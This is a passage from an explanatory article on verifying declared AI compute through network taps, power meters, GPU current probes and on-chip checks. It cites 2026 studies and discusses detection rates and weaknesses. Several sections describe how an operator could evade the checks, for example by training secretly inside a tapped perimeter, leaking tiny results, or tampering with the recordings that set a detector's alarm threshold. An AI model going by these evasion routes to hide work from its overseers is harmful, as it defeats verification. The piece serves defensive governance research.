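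An inspector could check the memory more directly by asking for random pieces of the weights and timing the reply. The reply would take one or two microseconds longer if the pieces had to be fetched from another server. Baker and colleagues suggest that network taps might be able to use this general approach to confirm that most of a cluster's memory holds certain weights. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

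### Work that never crosses a tapped wire

The operator could still spend a month training a secret model on data already in the building. The taps would not record the training, and every answer the inspector checks would still replay correctly. If the operator later sent the new weights out, the taps would log them, and the operator would have to explain the file. The design therefore makes it harder to take the results of secret work out of the building, but doesn't directly stop the work.

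Some valuable results are very small. Picking the best of a million candidate designs produces a result only 20 bits long, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that they can't block every channel that could carry so little data. The taps also miss any request that the provider sends to another building without taps.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful replays would show that the cluster had no time for hidden work. But this has the same problem as compute accounting, because even an honest operator's cluster is idle some of the time.

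Taps inside the data centre would capture more. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap the connections of individual chips. Links between servers carry less data and use more open designs, but reveal less. For a service that only answers queries, Cankaya suggests putting a tapped perimeter around each group of a few hundred accelerators. This should also limit secret training, because the groups could combine their work only through tapped links.

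### How much work can a power meter miss?

Hidden work uses electricity even if its results never leave the building. An inspector can measure that electricity with a meter on the power feed, without relying on the operator's software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work such a meter could rule out.

The same number of operations can use different amounts of energy. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. An inspector therefore has to accept any energy total that legitimate work could have produced.

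Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of the GPU's 16-bit capacity. If that work uses the least energy possible but the inspector has to allow for the most, the difference could power hidden 8-bit operations, at 0.51 picojoules each, equal to 90% of the GPU's full 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about the GPU's idle power adds another 26%, for a total of 116%. The GPU would also have time for the hidden work, because it is free 58% of the time and does 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit work.

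This limit is the worst case, since it assumes every uncertainty favours the cheater at once. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hides at least 41%. The limit falls to 5.9% if the inspector can rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions.

If the same percentages held for 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10^15 operations per second, hidden work over a month with the meter alone could reach 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With all the restrictions, it could reach about 1.5 × 10^24. Replays and power measurements are therefore much more useful together, though these figures extrapolate from measurements on a single GPU.

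### Recognising training from a GPU's current

A fast enough sensor can also record moment-to-moment changes in the current, which vary with the type of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether these changes could reveal hidden training.

Kimpson clamped a coil around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and sampled the current about 200,000 times per second, recording 23.4 hours in total. The GPU's declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. It also trained a model, both openly and disguised in five ways, and ran some programs unrelated to AI. A detector trained only on recordings of the declared work flagged whatever looked different.

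| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Five-second samples of training, open or disguised | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Five-second samples of answer writing | 0.6% wrongly flagged |
| Five-second samples of an idle GPU | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
| Episodes of training hidden among customer requests | 188 of 188 detected, with a median delay of 3 seconds |
| Continuous monitoring of 8.8 hours of declared work | One false alarm |

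The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the GPU was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The data can't rule out a rate of about six false alarms per hour while the GPU is generating answers. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 per hour across 10,000 GPUs. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million weights, and nobody tuned the disguises to fool this detector.

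### Workloads the detector hasn't seen

Kimpson's detector flags any work that doesn't resemble its training data. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of that data, the detector flagged every sample of prompt reading. The alarm was also on 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran programs unrelated to AI. An alarm therefore means that the work was undeclared, and the inspector still has to find out what it was.

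The inspector can at least notice this kind of failure. A worse one occurred when the detector hadn't learned what an idle GPU looks like, but the recordings used to set its alarm threshold included idling. The threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, and it gave no false alarms that could have alerted the inspector to the problem. An operator could cause a similar failure by secretly training during the recordings, so inspectors would need to supervise the recordings. They should also record on several days, because a detector based on a few minutes from one day flagged 29% of the answer writing from other days.

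Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took the opposite approach and trained a classifier on labelled examples. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads on an H200. The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. It detected only 48 to 88% of training under the hardest unfamiliar disguise, but an extra rule raised this to at least 98%.

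Kimpson rebuilt two versions of their classifier and tried them on the new recordings. One labelled all prompt reading as training, and the other completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A classifier that is highly accurate on new models evidently won't always work in a new setting.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the three researchers who wrote the study of power meters, describes a method for detecting training from the power use of an entire data centre. So far, they have tested it only on simulated data.

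### Can current identify the weights?

These studies identify the kind of work an accelerator is doing, but neither H200 study tested whether the weights can be identified. Replacing the 405-billion-weight model with the 70-billion one might change the pattern of the current, because the smaller model finishes each pass sooner. A fine-tuned copy would be much harder to detect, because it performs the same operations as the original on matrices of the same size.

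The values of the weights affect how much energy the GPU uses, but both detectors ignore the overall strength of the current. Kimpson's detector also flagged training equally often whether the GPU kept the changes to the weights or discarded them. For now, measuring the current can help with claim 4, that the machine ran nothing else, but can't establish claims 1 or 2.

Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals to recover weights from some neural networks. A more sensitive probe might therefore reveal more about the weights, but operators would have good reason to object to it.

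### On-chip or external checks?

The table compares the external methods with checks built into the accelerator.

| | On-chip checks | Network taps and replays | Current probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Firmware today; memory and arithmetic in proposed designs | Data that crosses the perimeter | The kind of work a GPU is doing |
| Access needed | The manufacturer's cooperation; the verifier can check reports remotely | Every external link, and a guarded building | The GPU's power cable, and probably continuous monitoring on site |
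| Cost | 1 to 3% of throughput for well-configured inference on a confidential GPU; mostly unknown for proposed circuits | Goal of less than 10% of the hardware's price, ideally less than 1% | No estimate for a whole data centre |
| Use with existing accelerators | Only features the chip already supports | Possible in principle, with parts already on sale | Possible, but tested on only one GPU at a time |
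| What the verifier must trust | The manufacturer, the factory and the chip's physical security | Its own devices, and the absence of any other way out | Its own probe, and the recordings of declared work |

The cost goal for taps comes from Cankaya and isn't based on a finished system.

On-chip checks are more practical for an ordinary customer, who can verify a chip's report remotely but can't send someone to clamp a coil around the provider's cables. External checks make more sense between rival states, which may be more willing to accept inspectors than each other's chips.

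On-chip counters and external probes can also be used together. A GPU's own counters provide more types of information than a coil, but software under the operator's control reads them and could replay old values. An external probe could reveal that those values don't match the GPU's actual activity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and the four that include on-chip checks also include external ones. The paper suggests that external measurements might cover accelerators without built-in security, but it is not yet known whether this would work in every case.
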